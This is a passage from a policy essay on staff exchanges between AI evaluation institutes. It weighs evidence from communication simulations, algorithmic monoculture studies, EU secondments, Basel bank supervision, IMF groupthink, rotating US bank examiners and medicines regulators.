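The models also differ in what people tell each other. Assaad (2025), in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, put three kinds of communication into one simulation. Ten people try to work out whether a hypothesis is true, and each gets one new piece of evidence in each of 100 rounds. They then do one of the following:

- pass on the evidence itself
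- move halfway towards the average belief of their contacts
- tell their contacts only whether they think the hypothesis is true

A fourth group doesn't communicate. All four start from the same private evidence, so any difference in accuracy comes from whether and how they communicate.

People who interpreted evidence correctly did best when they shared it, because each then had more of it. When some people gave evidence too much weight and others too little, and the evidence was weak, sharing it could be worse than sharing nothing, because some people misread each new result and became more confident of the wrong answer. Averaging beliefs worked best in that case because the errors partly cancelled out.

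Sharing only verdicts worked worst, and generally left groups less accurate than if nobody had spoken. Early evidence would mislead a few people, who then said that the hypothesis was false. Their contacts treated each statement as new evidence, became convinced and repeated it. Soon the verdicts outnumbered the real evidence. Whole groups sometimes became certain of the wrong answer even when the evidence was so clear that people working alone got it right.

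A staff exchange could involve any of the simulation's three kinds of contact. A visitor who brings logs and reads them with the host is sharing evidence. One who persuades both institutes to adjust how confident they are is averaging. A liaison officer who reports only that the home institute considers a model safe is passing on a verdict. The host may count that verdict as a second opinion even if the home institute reached it partly by listening to the host.

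This is a reason to give visitors access to raw results where security rules allow it. But sharing logs doesn't help much if everyone reads them with the same bias, and Assaad's simulation doesn't include that case. The biased people in it erred in different directions, which is why averaging worked. If all the evaluators tended to underrate models that refuse politely, their average would be just as wrong as each of them.

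Assaad's simulated people also treated each verdict as a fresh experiment and never learned whom to trust. Experienced evaluators would probably be more careful. The simulation shows how bare verdicts could mislead institutes. How often this happens would depend on how well their staff track where an opinion came from.

### When everyone takes the same advice

An exchange could spread a tool instead of an opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied companies that choose from the same job applicants, using either their own judgement or an algorithm available to all of them. The algorithm may be more accurate than each company's own staff, so it makes sense for each company to adopt it. Yet when they all use it, they can make worse hires overall because they repeat its mistakes, even if it never suddenly fails.

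The comparable case in a staff exchange is a visitor persuading the host to adopt a shared tool, such as a judge model. As with the three capable institutes, each evaluator's own result can improve while the joint result gets worse. The comparison is limited because companies compete for applicants, so one company's choice leaves fewer for the next, whereas several institutes can all find the same danger.

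*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring about hiring. It calculates the most a hiring market can lose when companies follow advice in their own interest, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves other models of monoculture for future work. Even a small average loss would be less reassuring in AI testing, where a government may care most about one rare, very serious miss.

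*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) describes a simulation that is closer to the work of evaluators. In it, 100 research teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do their research. The value of one decision depends on several others, so a change that helps one team may harm another. Teams can copy a successful contact, try a change within their own expertise, or ask an AI adviser that covers ten of the 20 decisions.

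The simplest adviser recommended to every team whatever the most successful team was currently doing in those ten areas. This made the teams' approaches 25% less varied on average. Moderate use of the adviser made teams more successful if those areas had little to do with the other ten. If the two sets of areas were closely linked, the adviser brought little or no benefit, and heavy use did harm.

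The adviser's effect also depended on the teams' own abilities. Teams with expertise in only five of the 20 decisions improved early and kept a small gain at the end. Those with expertise in 15 also improved early, but often finished worse off than they would have without the adviser. The three institutes followed much the same pattern, though for a different reason. Capable teams could have found better approaches themselves if they had kept exploring.

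Fazelpour and colleagues studied AI tools, not secondments, but a visiting expert can give the same kinds of advice. A visitor who applies their home institute's settings at every host is like the simple adviser. For example, a token limit that works well for short questions could cut off a host's long hacking test before the model had made any progress. A better visitor would first study the host's other choices, then suggest the change most likely to help there.

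In the simulation, an adviser of this second kind, recommending the single best change for each team, improved results over a much wider range of problems. When teams used it sparingly, it preserved their variety or slightly increased it. Another remedy, choosing at random among the most successful teams' approaches, helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate.

The personalised adviser had an unrealistic advantage, since it knew each team's full set of decisions and what every change would do. A visitor would have to learn a host's set-up from colleagues, who may not be able to put all of it into words, and the visitor would sometimes get it wrong. The teams could also tell immediately whether advice had worked, so bad advice wasted only one round. An evaluator who follows bad advice may not find out until a model that passed the test causes harm.

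Results improved further when teams focused on exploring the decisions that the adviser didn't cover. After an exchange on elicitation, for instance, a host could use the visitor's methods for that work and move its own specialists to reading logs or testing for dangers that neither institute had examined.

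## Do seconded officials adopt their hosts' views and bring them home?

March's simulation did not include newcomers who later return to a home institute, as seconded officials do. The best-studied case is the European Commission, where national officials work on temporary postings alongside permanent staff. Surveys suggest that most of them serve the Commission rather than their governments during the posting, and that much of their loyalty shifts back to their governments when they leave. Researchers asked them about loyalties, contacts and political views, but not about working methods, so the findings are only indirect evidence about AI evaluators.

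### The terms of a posting

The Commission calls these officials, including those at the EU AI Office, seconded national experts. Under the European Commission's *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008), the home employer keeps paying the official's salary and social security, and the Commission usually adds a living allowance. A posting initially lasts six months to two years, and the Commission can extend it to a total of four years, or exceptionally six. These rules still apply, according to the European Commission's *SNE recruitment* (2026), a notice for Croatian officials. Applicants need at least three years' professional experience and a year with their current employer.

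Secondees must act only in the EU's interest and may not take instructions from their own government, even though their home employer pays them. They cannot hold management posts or make commitments on the Commission's behalf. Before the posting starts, the host department describes the planned work to the secondee and the home employer, who both confirm in writing that they know of no conflict of interest.

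The rules also limit what secondees can take home. The EU owns the work they produce, they may not disclose confidential information without permission, and their duty of loyalty continues after they leave. An AI evaluator seconded on similar terms could go home knowing how to design a private test, but probably couldn't take the test questions.

Secondees are expected to return to their employers, who must keep them on staff during the posting. But the rules on the length of postings and on secondees' duties don't explicitly require them to go back, and they mention the possibility of an employment contract with the Commission afterwards.

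### Home government, host or profession?

In *The Compound Machinery of Government*, Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol (2008) asked whether secondees acted for their home government, the EU as a whole, their Commission department or their profession. They used 50 interviews and three surveys with 169 responses in total: 72 from current secondees (mostly Swedish and Norwegian), 46 from current Dutch secondees and 51 from former Dutch secondees.

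Most respondents thought that secondees acted as independent experts. Among the current Dutch secondees, 94% chose that end of the scale and 2% thought that secondees represented their governments. In the mostly Nordic group, the figures were 74% and 6%. The rules required independence, so respondents had a reason to give this answer, and Trondal and colleagues warn that people may have described themselves too favourably.

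The two Dutch groups also said how loyal they felt to various bodies. This table gives the share who called their loyalty fairly or very strong.

| Loyalty to | Current Dutch secondees | Former Dutch secondees |
|---|---|---|
| Home state or its administration | 33% | 72% |
| Home government | 13% | 45% |
| Home ministry | 73% | 77% |
| Their department in the Commission | 96% | 48% |
| The Commission as a whole | 70% | 42% |
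| The EU as a whole | 63% | 70% |
| Their profession or field | 71% | 81% |

Loyalty seems to depend heavily on where people currently work. Nearly all current secondees felt loyal to their Commission department, compared with about half of former ones. But loyalty to the EU as a whole was no weaker among those who had left. Trondal and colleagues conclude that secondees largely adopt the Commission's outlook while they work there, but that the secondment has little lasting effect on them.

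The home ministry is an exception. Almost three quarters of current secondees still felt loyal to it, about the same share as among former secondees. Trondal and colleagues count this as loyalty to a department, not to the home country, and that classification makes secondees look more detached from home than they were. About half of the current Dutch secondees were also in touch at least weekly with home ministries in their policy area. For AI evaluators, the closest equivalent of the ministry is the home institute, so these figures suggest that an evaluator could become attached to a host without becoming less attached to the home institute.

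Another weakness of the comparison is that the current and former secondees were different people. If the former secondees had always felt closer to their government, the table would look the same without any change in loyalty. The two groups of current secondees also differed a lot. Only 6% of the mostly Nordic group had weekly contact with home ministries in their policy area, so the Dutch figures may not apply to other countries.

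In a later and larger survey, of about 400 secondees, Trondal, Murdoch and Geys tested the fear that governments use secondees as Trojan horses. They concluded that most were likely to be relatively free of their governments' influence, which supports the general finding of independence. *The Autonomy of National officials in the European Commission* (2015), their summary for a general audience, links secondees' independence to their home institution, how the Commission treated them, whom they stayed in contact with, and what they wanted to do after the contract.

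Independence also varied with the home government's politics. *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission* (Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, 2016) found that secondees were more likely to see themselves as their government's representatives if their country wanted to keep regulation and policy under national control. An AI institute might expect something similar of a visitor whose government wanted to control international testing standards.

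The secondees interviewed for the 2008 study behaved quite differently from one another. One former Dutch secondee examined papers from his own ministry so critically that his colleagues at home resented it, though he thought he had saved them from embarrassing mistakes. Another said his head of unit at the Commission had used him to leak information to his Dutch employer. Several secondees believed France made much more deliberate use of its officials in Brussels than their own governments did, but this was an outside impression, since no French secondees took part in the surveys.

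This is moderately reassuring for a host AI institute. Most visitors would probably try to do the host's work properly, even though another government pays their salary. But a survey average is little help in estimating the risk that one visitor will pass on a company's secrets, and a single leak could seriously harm an institute that tests unreleased models.

### Did the posting change them?

Officials who like the EU are probably more likely to apply for a job in Brussels, so if secondees are unusually pro-European, they may have been that way before they arrived. Researchers call this self-selection, as opposed to socialisation, in which people take on the norms of a group they have joined.

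People can also adapt to a group without being convinced. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, distinguishes three mechanisms:

- strategic calculation, in which people conform because they expect a reward or want to avoid a penalty
- role playing, in which they behave as their position seems to require
- normative suasion, in which arguments persuade them that the group's norms are right

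The Dutch figures look most like role playing, since loyalty to the Commission was much weaker among people who no longer worked there. For AI evaluators, the reason they adopt a host's practice could affect whether they keep it. A visitor who reads every log because the host expects it may stop after returning to an institute where nobody does, while one who has become convinced that unread logs hide mistakes has a reason to continue.

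Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, tried to separate socialisation from other explanations for officials' views. She used two surveys of the Commission's most senior permanent officials, one from the mid-1990s with 105 responses and one from 2001 and 2002 with 93. The officials rated on a seven-point scale whether the Commission or the member states should lead the EU.

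After Hooghe allowed for officials' backgrounds and interests, each extra year at the Commission was associated with only 0.014 points more support for a stronger EU. At that rate, an official would need 71 years to move from neutral to mildly in favour. Growing up in a federal country such as Germany, where people are used to sharing power between levels of government, predicted support better.

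For officials who had joined before the age of 30, however, each extra year went with 0.077 more points, so the same one-point change would take about 13 years. Even at this faster rate, a four-year posting would move someone by only about 0.3 points. Secondees need several years of experience before they apply, and many have gained it in a national administration, so they are more like Hooghe's older recruits.

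Self-selection didn't fully explain the officials' views either. Only about a quarter of the officials Hooghe interviewed said they had joined because they believed in European integration, while 39% mentioned building a career. But people who join for their careers can already hold pro-European views. Hooghe suggests that officials acquired many of those views at home, through national politics and earlier jobs.

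Career interests mattered more when the question affected officials directly. In the first survey, officials' career prospects explained their views on national influence within the Commission much better than socialisation did, but this pattern did not hold in the second survey. A visiting AI evaluator who hopes for a permanent job at the host institute has a similar reason to speak well of its tests.

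Hooghe compared people who had served for different lengths of time. That can mislead if officials who dislike the Commission leave early, because long-serving staff will then look more supportive even if nobody has changed their mind. In 2016, Connolly and Kassim wrote in *'Supranationalism' in question* that researchers still disagreed about whether staff form their beliefs before or after they join.

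### Following the same officials over time

Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018), in *Do International Institutions Matter?*, came closer to measuring change. They took two anonymous surveys of permanent Commission staff, from 2008 and 2014, and matched respondents exactly on age, gender, nationality, education, department and year of joining. They could be fairly confident that the 165 officials they matched had answered both surveys.

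Most officials' views on the Commission's role had changed little in six years. Murdoch and colleagues then compared staff in departments that the Commission had restructured between the surveys with staff in other departments. On a five-point scale, support for a stronger Commission fell by 0.16 points in the restructured departments and rose by 0.16 points in the others. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. The difference came mainly from women and from officials who had joined after the age of 30.

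Murdoch and colleagues take this as evidence that officials absorb the Commission's values and that an unexpected restructuring can interrupt the process. Anger at the restructuring is a simpler explanation. One of the two survey statements was that the Commission's political leaders, who had imposed the restructuring, should become the government of the EU. Angry staff could have agreed less with that statement without any socialisation having been interrupted. Only about a quarter of the 165 officials worked in restructured departments, so a few unhappy people could also have affected the result.

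These officials had already served more than ten years on average. If the Commission changes people mostly in their first months, the surveys were too late to detect it. Hooghe looked for faster change among newcomers and found none, but she too studied permanent staff. Neither study can show how a posting of a year or two affects someone who expects to go home.

A better study would begin before the official leaves. CD4D (2023), a programme that sends people living in the Netherlands to work temporarily at institutions elsewhere, planned to collect interviews and surveys before the assignment, after it and one year later, and to include colleagues and host institutions as well as participants. Hooghe suggests comparing successful applicants with rejected ones. If both groups already shared the host's views when they applied, the posting could not have caused the similarity.

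### What happens when they return

The EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, says in *What is a Seconded National Expert (SNE)?* (2020) that secondees should bring their experience to the agency and take what they learn back to their national administrations. Former secondees to the European Commission often found that their employers had little interest in what they had learned.

Many of the secondees Trondal and colleagues interviewed said their home organisations had not contacted them during the posting. Secondees summed up the attitude at home as "Out of sight, out of mind". One Dutch official sent a newsletter to colleagues in The Hague and went back regularly for meetings, but senior managers paid little attention. Another knew his boss was coming to visit someone in the same Commission department, but the boss never stopped by to ask how he was doing.

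Sometimes the distance was deliberate. One Dutch secondee said his home ministry had told staff to avoid him in Brussels in case he passed on confidential information. AI institutes could easily do the same, because a visitor may learn about unreleased models or weaknesses in a company's safeguards. Colleagues at home might then stop asking about things the visitor could safely share, such as how the host checks its judge models.

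Most working contacts also faded after secondees went home. Two thirds of the current Dutch secondees dealt at least weekly with colleagues in other Commission departments, while 22% of the former ones were in touch that often with anyone at the Commission. Many former secondees described the drop as dramatic and called it a "missed opportunity" for their employers. Less frequent contact may still be useful. One former secondee said he got in touch with his old colleagues informally, and an evaluator who has a problem with a test may only need to know whom to call.

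Governments can do something about this. The Dutch diplomatic mission to the EU appointed a coordinator for the careers of Dutch officials in Brussels and began organising more events for them. All the current Dutch secondees whom Trondal and colleagues interviewed said they took part. This shows that the mission had started paying attention to them, but not that ministries at home made better use of what they learned.

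Trondal and colleagues give no figure for how many secondees never went back. They reached 51 of 91 former Dutch secondees, partly by asking people for the names of others, and may well have missed some who had moved to other countries or left government. They add that people who had strongly adopted the Commission's outlook would find it harder to return. If such people took other jobs and dropped out of the sample, the survey would understate how much a posting can change someone, and home employers would have lost the people who had learned the most.

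### From loyalties to testing methods

A seconded official's loyalty to the host can change separately from their use of its methods. A returning evaluator could stop feeling attached to UK AISI within a month and still use its way of setting token limits because it gave better results. Another might come home admiring the host but be unable to run its tests on the home institute's computers. The fading loyalty of former Commission secondees is therefore weak evidence that AI evaluators would forget what they learned.

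The current secondees' strong attachment to their departments is more relevant. March's model suggests that a visitor is most useful while still disagreeing with the host, and someone who feels at home in a team may be slower to criticise it. But a loyal visitor could still criticise a host to help it, as the Dutch official thought he was doing when he criticised his own ministry's papers. The surveys had no question about how often secondees told their Commission colleagues that they were wrong.

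Both current and former secondees felt strong loyalty to their profession. This could matter a lot in a technical field, where an evaluator who feels answerable to other scientists may resist pressure from either institute to soften a result. This loyalty would help less against a mistake that the whole profession shared.

The lack of interest at home is probably the finding that applies best to AI institutes, because it doesn't depend on anyone's political views. A busy institute could ignore a returning engineer just as a Dutch ministry ignored a returning official. It would then learn little good practice from the exchange, but it would also be less likely to adopt the host's mistakes. The number of secondments would therefore be a poor measure of how much institutes influence each other.

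Governments could record the methods of individual evaluators, as well as those of institutes, before and after an exchange. An evaluator would test a model before leaving, a comparable one on returning and another a year later, noting every choice each time. A colleague who had applied for the posting but not gone would do the same. If the returning evaluator had adopted the host's methods and the colleague had not, the posting would be a likely cause, though one pair could not prove it.

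## Did close ties between bank supervisors spread good practice or shared errors?

Bank supervisors have worked together across borders for about fifty years, and the financial crisis of 2008 showed that some of their shared ideas were wrong. Their cooperation spread good practice, above all minimum capital requirements, but it also encouraged banks in many countries to make the same bad investments. Few supervisors moved between countries, so both effects came mainly from common rules that powerful governments wanted. The best evidence on what happens when different examiners judge the same bank comes from within the United States.

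### A club in Basel

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards for banks. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, central bank governors from the Group of Ten countries founded it at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed. It has met three or four times a year since its first meeting in February 1975, and now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

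Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, used archives and biographies to study the early members of the Basel Committee. Between 1975 and 1987, 127 people attended its meetings, and he found biographies of 50. Of these, 24 had worked abroad for at least a year or belonged to several other international groups, but most had mainly national careers. A few went on secondment, for example to the central bank of Zambia or the European Commission. The Committee itself brought members together only for meetings, after which they returned to their home institutions.

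At first the Committee's members wanted to learn from each other and had no plans to harmonise their rules. In June 1976 the German delegates passed round letters that their authorities had sent to German banks about internal audits and currency trading. In 1981 a Belgian delegate said that a Committee questionnaire on the risks of lending to foreign countries had helped his authority in its talks with Belgian banks. An expert visiting another AI evaluator might share practice in much the same way, and colleagues there would be free to ignore it.

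A year after that discussion, a debt crisis in Latin America threatened many of the banks that the members supervised. The Committee had discussed this danger but had not prevented it. The talks may still have made the crisis less severe, but nobody can know how severe it would have been if the supervisors had never met.

### How the club came to write rules

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Until 1981, American supervisors had no fixed minimum for capital and mainly checked that each bank had about as much as similar banks. Capital fell across the whole group while risks grew, and no single bank stood out. If AI institutes check their results mainly against each other's, their work could likewise get worse without any one institute standing out.

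Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, pressed for common capital standards in 1984, and the Committee received a mandate to work on them. Drach writes that Japan, France and Germany opposed the project. The Committee's chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, gained the power to make recommendations that some members did not support.

In 1987 the American and British authorities went ahead with a joint proposal. In *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US*, the Bank of England hoped that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking* reported that Volcker and the governor of the Bank of England had pushed for the agreement. Requiring more capital for riskier loans was new to the United States, but Britain already did it. The Committee published its own proposal in December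 1987, and the governors approved it in July 1988.

Kapstein (1992), in *Between power and purpose*, attributes the agreement to the political power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain. He says the central bankers initially disagreed about how to strengthen the system, and he does not argue that they were an epistemic community, Haas's term for a network of like-minded experts. Years of meetings may have made the rules easier to write, since the governors needed people who understood banking in several countries. But after nine years of friendly contact, there was still no common standard when Volcker pressed for one.

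The 1988 accord set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. If a group of loans worth £100 million had a weight of 50%, the bank counted it as £50 million and needed £4 million of capital. Safer assets had lower weights, so banks needed less capital for them.

Nearly every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted this system. Poorer countries with small banks have since adopted later versions, although the rules were designed for much larger financial markets. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), which draws on studies of eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, finds that these countries had strong incentives to follow international standards, both for their reputation and to compete for business. Countries can have both incentives without exchanging staff.

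An agreement that depends on powerful governments can also weaken when they lose interest. Christie (2025), in *Basel Under Siege*, asks whether the United States will pull back from the next stage of the Basel standards, as it has from other international agreements. If it did, countries could end up with different rules even if their supervisors still got on well.

### Value at risk

In January 1996 the Committee extended its rules to market risk, the danger of losing money when prices change. For the first time, it let banks calculate part of their required capital with their own models, subject to strict standards. These models estimated value at risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely.

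Suppose a bank uses price changes from the past 500 trading days to work out how much its current portfolio would have gained or lost on each day. If the portfolio would have lost more than £10 million on only five of those days, its one-day value at risk at the 99% level is £10 million, meaning the bank expects to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred.

Value at risk does not show how much more the bank could lose. The losses on those five days could have been £11 million or £100 million, and the value at risk would be the same. It also depends on the period the bank chooses, because 500 calm days make almost any portfolio look safe. Banks that all use the same calm period will underestimate the same risk.

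Similar models could also make banks sell at the same time. Suppose ten banks hold the same bonds and each has a limit of £10 million on its value at risk. Prices start to swing, and every bank's estimate rises to £13 million. To get back under the limit, each bank has to sell almost a quarter of its bonds. One bank could do this without much effect, but ten banks selling together would push prices down further. The new losses would raise their estimates again and lead to more sales. A supervisor who checked each bank separately could conclude that all ten were being careful.

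Value at risk could spread among regulators without staff exchanges because the Committee wrote it into an international standard. National authorities then decided whether to approve each bank's model. The standard also let the Committee correct the method everywhere, though slowly. In 2016, twenty years after first allowing value at risk, the Committee issued new market risk rules that based capital mainly on the average loss in the worst cases.

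### What the 2008 crisis showed

Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that common rules helped spread the crisis. The Basel rules made it advantageous for banks to hold securities that paid out from pools of mortgages and other loans, including some American mortgages to people with poor credit. Because the same rules applied in many countries, foreign banks wanted these securities too.

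Many banks held such securities through separate vehicles that raised money with short-term debt. In January 2007, commercial banks sponsored vehicles with $714 billion of this debt in US dollars, and banks from outside the United States sponsored $412 billion of it, so when American borrowers began to default, the losses reached banks in many countries. The common rules are only one possible reason the exposure spread so far. Foreign banks might have wanted the higher returns anyway.

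Romano, drawing on the economist Gary Gorton, attributes the panic itself to a different cause, a run on short-term lending outside the regulated banking system. Lenders could not tell who held the bad mortgages, so they stopped renewing loans. Borrowers had to sell assets quickly, prices collapsed, and accounting rules made other banks record losses even if they had sold nothing. Banks did sell at the same time, but the main trigger was lost funding, so the crisis was not a clean test of value at risk.

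By mid-2007 this less regulated sector had gross liabilities of about $22 trillion, compared with $14 trillion for traditional banks, although the $22 trillion includes double counting. The Federal Reserve collected little information about the sector. Supervisors shared this blind spot because most of the activity was outside their remit, so examining ordinary banks better would not have been enough. AI institutes would have the same problem with a dangerous model that its developer used only internally and never gave them to test.

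The Bank for International Settlements adds other causes. Banks had borrowed too much, held too little cash or other assets they could sell quickly, and managed their risks badly. These problems came partly from flaws in the common rules and partly from banks and national supervisors failing to do their jobs.

### Groupthink at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is supposed to warn its member countries about economic dangers, but it gave little warning of the financial crisis. Its internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, blamed groupthink, among other causes, in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). Most of the staff were economists with similar ideas, who believed that markets would largely discipline themselves and that a major crisis was unlikely in a rich country.

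IMF staff were also reluctant to challenge the American and British authorities, who had better data and many highly qualified economists. The evaluators suggested this was "intellectual capture", meaning that staff were too impressed by the people they were meant to assess. Staff at a small AI institute could be too impressed by UK AISI or a leading AI company in the same way.

An internal task force even circulated some of the mistaken reports as good practice. In early 2007 it recommended the IMF's recent work on Iceland, which had found the country's financial system relatively robust, as an example of good analysis. But Iceland's banks had grown from about 100% of its annual economic output in 2003 to almost 1,000%, and the crisis reached them in 2008. The task force also praised a report on the United States that found little risk to the financial system there. It had judged the reports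 by how thorough they looked, before anyone knew whether their conclusions were right.

Some people at the IMF saw the danger, but the IMF made too little use of their differing views. One member of its executive board said that Iceland was behaving like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. An IMF publication identified some of the wider risks, but almost half of the country economists who answered a survey seldom or never used it. Several senior staff felt that strongly disagreeing with the prevailing view could "ruin one's career".

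More movement of staff might have helped here. The evaluators criticised departments for working in isolation, and economists for undervaluing financial specialists. A specialist posted to a country team could have told it about risks that colleagues elsewhere had noticed. But the posting would have achieved little if the team still thought financial questions unimportant or its members feared for their careers.

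The evaluators wrote with hindsight and acknowledged that their ranking of causes was subjective. In a staff response, the IMF (2011) pointed to reforms already under way, including an exercise to look for early signs of trouble. That exercise could help only if staff were willing to discuss bad news frankly.

Some countries also benefited from moving more slowly than the IMF recommended. The IMF had encouraged India, for example, to keep opening its financial markets. Some senior officials later partly credited India's cautious banking system and gradual reforms for its resilience. This is weak evidence, because officials tend to defend their own country's choices, but it fits the idea that different policies fail at different times.

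### Should countries have different rules?

Romano concludes that countries should keep at least some differences in their financial rules. Regulators do not know all the ways a crisis could start or how banks will respond to a new rule. A mistake that might have damaged only one country can damage many at once if it is in a common rule. Different rules also let regulators compare results. In another article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, she proposes a way for countries to experiment within the Basel system.

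She does not oppose cooperation. Securities regulators in many countries have agreements to help each other with investigations, though they don't all have the same rules. AI institutes could similarly exchange staff and evidence without adopting the same tests.

Common rules are also slow to change because many countries have to agree. The Committee spent almost six years preparing Basel II, which it published in 2004, and the crisis began three years later. AI models change much faster than banks, so a test that took six years to agree on would probably be useless by the time it was adopted.

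The first reply to Romano is that separate national rules had not worked well either. Before 1988 the capital of large international banks was falling, and a country that required more would have put its own banks at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. By September 1993 all large international banks in the Group of Ten countries met the new common minimum. After the 2008 crisis the Committee demanded more and better capital, and countries could still set requirements above the minimum. A common minimum therefore leaves room for useful differences, as long as it does not steer banks towards the same risky assets.

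A common standard can also expose weak national rules. Between 2012 and 2016 the Committee reviewed how every member had put the Committee's capital standard into practice, and many members changed their national rules to match it more closely. Without a common standard, reviewers would have had trouble showing that a country's rules fell short. But these reviews checked whether members followed the standard, so a country could pass even if the standard was wrong.

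Different rules would not have been enough to keep banks different either. Goodhart and Wagner (2012) point out in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* that large banks had come to operate in the same markets and do similar things. They criticise Basel III, the rules that followed the crisis, for ignoring this. *Appreciating diversity*, which summarises their argument, explains that banks have reasons to become alike even without regulation. One is that governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together.

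AI institutes have a milder version of that incentive. If one institute misses a danger that the others found, its managers will have to explain why, but if all the institutes miss it, the managers of each can say they followed accepted practice.

### Common rules and different results

Common rules can still produce different results. Under the later Basel rules, many banks could use their own models to calculate how risky their loans were. With a minimum capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, a bank that gave £100 million of loans a risk weight of 50% needed £4 million of capital. If another bank's model gave the same loans a weight of 35%, that bank needed only £2.8 million. Both could correctly report that they had met the minimum.

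At the height of the crisis, investors lost faith in the ratios banks reported. The Committee later compared banks' calculations and found what the Bank for International Settlements calls a "worrying" degree of variability. Some variation was reasonable, because one bank's borrowers may be safer than another's. In 2017 the Committee limited how far a bank's own models could reduce its required capital.

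These differences did not provide the independent check that Romano wants. Every bank could save money by making its loans look safe, so their models could differ and still all be too optimistic. The same might happen if AI companies ran their own tests under a common standard. Government institutes have less reason to want AI systems to look safe, but those that depend on companies for access may still face some of the same pressure.

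### When two examiners take turns

American states license many of the country's banks, and state and federal examiners both supervise them. A 1994 law led the examiners to take turns at many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. The order of examiners was set by the timetable, so a bank in trouble could not simply choose the more lenient one.

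Examiners rated each bank from 1, the best, to 5, the worst. Federal examiners gave 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. Agarwal and colleagues say federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, although the ratio is closer to 1.6. State examiners gave more of the upgrades, so the average rating got worse after federal visits and recovered a little after state ones. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

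Federal and state examiners used the same rating system, but state examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, probably because they worried about jobs and lending in their state. They were also more lenient in states that spent less of their budget on training or had fewer experienced examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

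They think state leniency delayed action against weak banks. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures. Banks rated more harshly by federal examiners than by state examiners were also more likely to become "problem banks" later. This second finding is weaker evidence because a problem bank is one that examiners rate 4 or 5, so it partly shows that earlier ratings predicted later ones.

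The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), objected to an earlier draft, arguing that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate and that state examiners understand local conditions. It also pointed out that the largest banks to need rescuing in 2008 were under federal supervision. The association was defending its own members, but its point about accuracy is fair, because we cannot tell from the ratings alone which examiners were right.

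CSBS also wrote that the two sides discussed examinations regularly and often took part in each other's. If so, the ratings were less independent than the timetable suggests, and the two sides might have differed more without that contact. Yet over the 15 years as a whole they still differed clearly, despite frequent contact and a common rating system, probably because the examiners still worked for institutions with different interests and resources.

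When examiners take turns, each gives a separate rating, and a pattern of disagreement can reveal that one is too lenient or too strict. A mixed team usually gives one agreed rating, which may be better than either examiner's own but hides their disagreements. CSBS says that state and federal examiners could issue separate reports if they disagreed at the end of a joint examination, but that they rarely did.

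Taking turns also has a drawback, because the stricter examiner is there only half the time. Both examiners had supervised the banks at the same time before the rotation began. Afterwards, ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks outside the system. Some banks also seem to have adjusted their accounts in the six months before a federal visit. Similarly, an AI company that knew which institute would test its next model could prepare for that institute's methods.

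AI institutes would learn more if two of them tested the same model separately before comparing results, as three did in November 2024. That would cost more than taking turns, but a change in the model could not explain a difference between their scores.

### Mixed teams in Europe

The European Central Bank (ECB) has gone further in mixing staff. Since November 2014 it has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and national supervisors, usually led by someone from outside the bank's home country. Team members work together far more closely than Basel delegates, who meet a few times a year.

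Agarwal and colleagues, writing while European governments were still planning this system, expected national supervisors to know their local banks better but to be more protective of them, especially in a recession. They therefore recommended rules that would let more distant supervisors step in at set points. A mixed team pairs local experts with colleagues who have less reason to protect a local bank.

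This could spread good practice quickly, because a supervisor from one country can see how colleagues from several others read the same accounts. It could also spread errors, because the team reaches a common view and its members may take the same methods to their next bank. A national supervisor who disagreed would be easier to overlook in a team than in a separate authority that published its own rating.

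It is hard to tell how much mixing nationalities within supervisory teams has achieved, because the ECB also gained new legal powers, took over final decisions from national authorities and applied a more uniform approach to supervision. If banks became safer after 2014, any of these changes could be the reason, as could the stricter Basel rules that were coming into force. A fairer test would compare teams with different mixes of nationalities, supervising banks under the same rules, and check which teams noticed problems before the banks reported losses.

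## What do exchanges between health agencies show?

Medicines regulators have swapped staff since 2009, and outsiders can compare their decisions. The closest parallel to the AI institutes is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union. They usually reach the same decision on a new medicine, but they disagree much more often when the evidence is thin. This suggests they agree largely because they see the same evidence, and less because they are in close contact. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a different problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when most of its advisers on infection control came from one profession.

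### Liaison officials and expert meetings

On 12 September 2003 the FDA, EMA and the European Commission signed a confidentiality arrangement. According to EMA's *20 years EU/US collaboration on medicines regulation* (2023), the arrangement lets the agencies send each other unredacted files containing companies' commercial secrets. A group of cancer specialists from the two agencies began meeting regularly in 2004, and by 2023 there were 31 specialist groups, known as clusters.

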